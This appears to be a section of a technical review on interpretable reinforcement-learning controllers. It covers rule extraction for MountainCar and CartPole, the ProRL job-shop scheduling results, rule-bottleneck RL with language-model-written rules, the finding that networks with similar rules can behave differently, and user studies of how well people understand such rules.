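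The MountainCar list also shows that people can read rules without understanding them. Its first rule is to push right if the car is moving right. The next three test the car's position. The third pushes right if the position is above 0.30, and the fourth pushes left if it is below 0.60. Any state that reaches the fourth rule must have a position of 0.30 or less, so the fourth rule always applies and no later rule can. The third rule almost never applies, because the second already handles nearly every state it covers. In practice, the whole list means "push in the direction the car is already moving", but Shahnazari and colleagues present it as a five-rule strategy. A reader can work out the shorter version in a few minutes, but the readable format doesn't make it obvious.

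### A program that chooses among scheduling rules

Factory scheduling is closer to the cluster scheduling that RL-Hybrid does. In the job-shop problem, each job consists of steps that must run in order on particular machines, and the goal is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, which learns a short program that picks one of five standard rules, such as "shortest processing time first", for each scheduling decision. Both the rules and the conditions for switching between them are readable.

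ProRL searches on two levels. It changes the structure of the program at random, then tunes the numbers in each new version by building a statistical model of how they affect the result and trying the most promising values. One of the programs it found begins with the test

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

LD, JD and ST measure how evenly the machines' load, the jobs' remaining time and the shortest remaining steps are spread. AM and AO are the shares of machines and steps that are available. If the test succeeds, the program favours the job with the most work remaining. Otherwise, it uses a second test of the same kind to choose between the job with the fewest steps left and the one with the shortest next step.

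If all five measures are 0.5, the sum is 0.235, so the job with the most remaining work goes first. If ST rises to 0.7, the sum falls to −0.133, the second test succeeds, and the job with the fewest steps left goes first, which is nearly the opposite choice. A planner can confirm this with a calculator but would be unlikely to predict it. It is therefore easier to explain a decision the program has made than to predict its next one.

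The table shows how much longer each method's schedule was than the best known schedule, on a standard set of test problems.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network choosing among the rules | ProRL | Best neural scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71% | 16.96% | 9.14% | 6.50% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.44% | 20.83% | 14.87% | 12.70% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.57% | 16.67% | 7.08% | 6.70% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74% | 7.06% | 1.02% | 1.70% |

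ProRL clearly beat the network that chose among the same rules. A network can represent a program this simple, so the network's poor result must come from training. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is finished. The neural schedulers in the last column have more freedom because they choose individual steps or improve complete schedules, and they did better than ProRL on all but the largest problems. On those, ProRL even beat a conventional solver that had an hour per problem (3.90%).

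ProRL trained a separate program for each problem, using up to 10,000 simulated schedules, and scored it on that same problem. The results show that a short program can fit a known set of jobs well. A cluster constantly receives new jobs, so it would need a program that also works on jobs it wasn't trained on.

### Rules written by a language model

*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads a description of the current situation and writes five candidate rules. A small learned policy picks one, and the language model then works out the action that follows from it and writes an explanation. In a heat-warning task, for example, one candidate rule is to issue a warning above 105°F as long as at least three warnings remain in the season's budget.

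The reward combines the result in the task with a grade from the language model, which answers three yes-or-no questions about the rule, including whether a reader could infer the best action from it. When Tec and colleagues removed the grade, performance stayed about the same but the rules became vaguer. Rewarding only results does not favor a clear rule over a vague one that leads to the same action.

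They tested the system on heat warnings and on two simulations of hospitals that assign a few monitoring devices to new mothers. When both had 2,000 training steps, the system beat a standard learned policy in all three settings. With 100,000 steps, the standard policy beat the rule-based system in both hospital simulations but not on heat warnings.

An operator can read the chosen rule but can't say why it was chosen over the other four, because a neural network makes the choice. The language model also writes new candidate rules for every situation, so the operator can't predict from the current rule what the system will do later, as they could with a fixed list like BASIL's.

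### Similar rules, different behaviour

An auditor might want to use extracted rules to compare two controllers, such as a scheduler before and after retraining. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested whether similar rules mean similar behaviour. Liu trained eight networks on CartPole with the same method but different random starting points, then divided each of the task's four measurements into four ranges, giving 4⁴ = 256 cells. An action became the rule for a cell if the network chose it there at least eight times during training and in at least 70% of its decisions in that cell.

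Liu measured the overlap of two rule lists as the number of rules in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For example, two lists of 100 rules that share 73 have an overlap of 73/127, or 0.57. The two networks that Liu compared in detail had an overlap of 0.58. They had rules for 77 of the same cells, and the rules agreed in all 77. An auditor could easily conclude that the networks behave alike.

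Liu then collected 10,000 new states, half from each network's own runs, and compared the actions the two networks chose in each. The networks chose the same action in 51.4% of the states. Choosing at random between the two possible actions would give 50% agreement on average.

The two networks keep the system in different states. In the states that the second network visited, the first chose the same push 4,994 times out of 5,000, while the second divided its choices almost evenly. In the first network's states, the second always chose the opposite push. The networks probably balance the pole around slightly different positions, so each pushes to correct states that are normal for the other. In Liu's tests, the first network kept the pole up for the full 500 steps, while the second averaged 131. The comparison of rules did not reveal this difference in skill.

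The rules also describe each network incompletely. On average across the eight networks, the rules covered 48% of a network's decisions in new runs and matched the network's choice in 89% of those cases. A reader of the rules could therefore have predicted roughly four decisions in ten.

Liu measured agreement for only one pair of networks, on one simple task, and acknowledges that the cells may be too coarse. Two networks can follow the same rule on average in a cell and still disagree in most of the states inside it. Finer cells or two equally skilled networks might show higher agreement. Even so, the result shows that networks with similar rules can behave differently.

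An auditor can avoid this error by replaying the same recorded states through both controllers and counting how often their decisions differ. The states should come from both controllers' runs, because each may behave oddly in states that only the other one reaches. For a scheduler that retrains every day, this test takes little effort and needs no rules.

Liu's other experiments suggest two further checks. One is to measure how often the controller uses its readable rules. Liu combined the eight networks' rules into a single controller, with the networks' average vote as the fallback in cells without a rule. In an early version that required 90% consistency instead of 70%, so few rules qualified that the controller never used them and the fallback made every decision.

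The other check is whether the rules came from the controller as it runs in use. During training, a network tries out less likely actions, but in use it usually takes the most likely one. On Acrobot, the combined rules scored −443 when Liu extracted them from training decisions and −142 when they came from the actions the networks would take in use. On CartPole, the training decisions gave slightly better rules (206 against 191). Using the actions the networks would take in use therefore doesn't always improve the score, but it does make the rules describe the controller that will run.

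### Tests with people

Model size, language-model grades and performance are indirect measures of understanding. In a direct test, people predict or correct the controller. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a test in which 231 online participants predicted an agent's actions from a decision tree, a program or one of two kinds of text. Participants' answers, weighted by their confidence, were significantly better with the tree than with either text. But participants with little computing experience did better with one of the texts than with the tree or the program. The best format therefore depends on the reader, so a tree that suits an engineer may not suit a night-shift operator.

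A smaller study, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), asked 15 people to work through a tree, a list of rules and a small network by hand for five CartPole states each. The researchers timed them and asked how usable they found each format. This tests whether people can apply a rule to a given state. An operator has the harder task of predicting which states the system will reach, and that difficulty caused the surprise in Liu's experiment.

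Tec and colleagues asked 40 people to choose between their system's explanations and those of a language model that reasoned without the learned choice of rules. Participants preferred the new system's explanations in both the heat-warning and the hospital tasks. Preferring an explanation is weaker evidence of understanding than being able to predict what the controller will do, because people can like an explanation that gives the wrong reason.

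None of these participants ran the controller they were judging or had to correct it, so there is little evidence that rules help operators predict or correct a learned controller. Some cases from engineers are encouraging. In the cooling trial, for example, the researchers and Trane found errors in BCOOLER's constraints by comparing its decisions with those of the old rules. But nobody measured whether the engineers would have found those errors as quickly without readable rules.

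A better test could use logs like the one at the start of this section. Operators would see the queue and the free GPUs, predict the next decision and look for a planted fault. One group would get only the log, a second would also get the greedy rule, and a third would get the log and a decision tree trained to copy the network. The researchers would have to compare the results with simple guessing, because if the network picked the null action in 90% of rounds, an operator who always predicted it would be right 90% of the time without understanding anything. The score should count mainly the rounds in which a job fits and the network might reasonably start it or decline.
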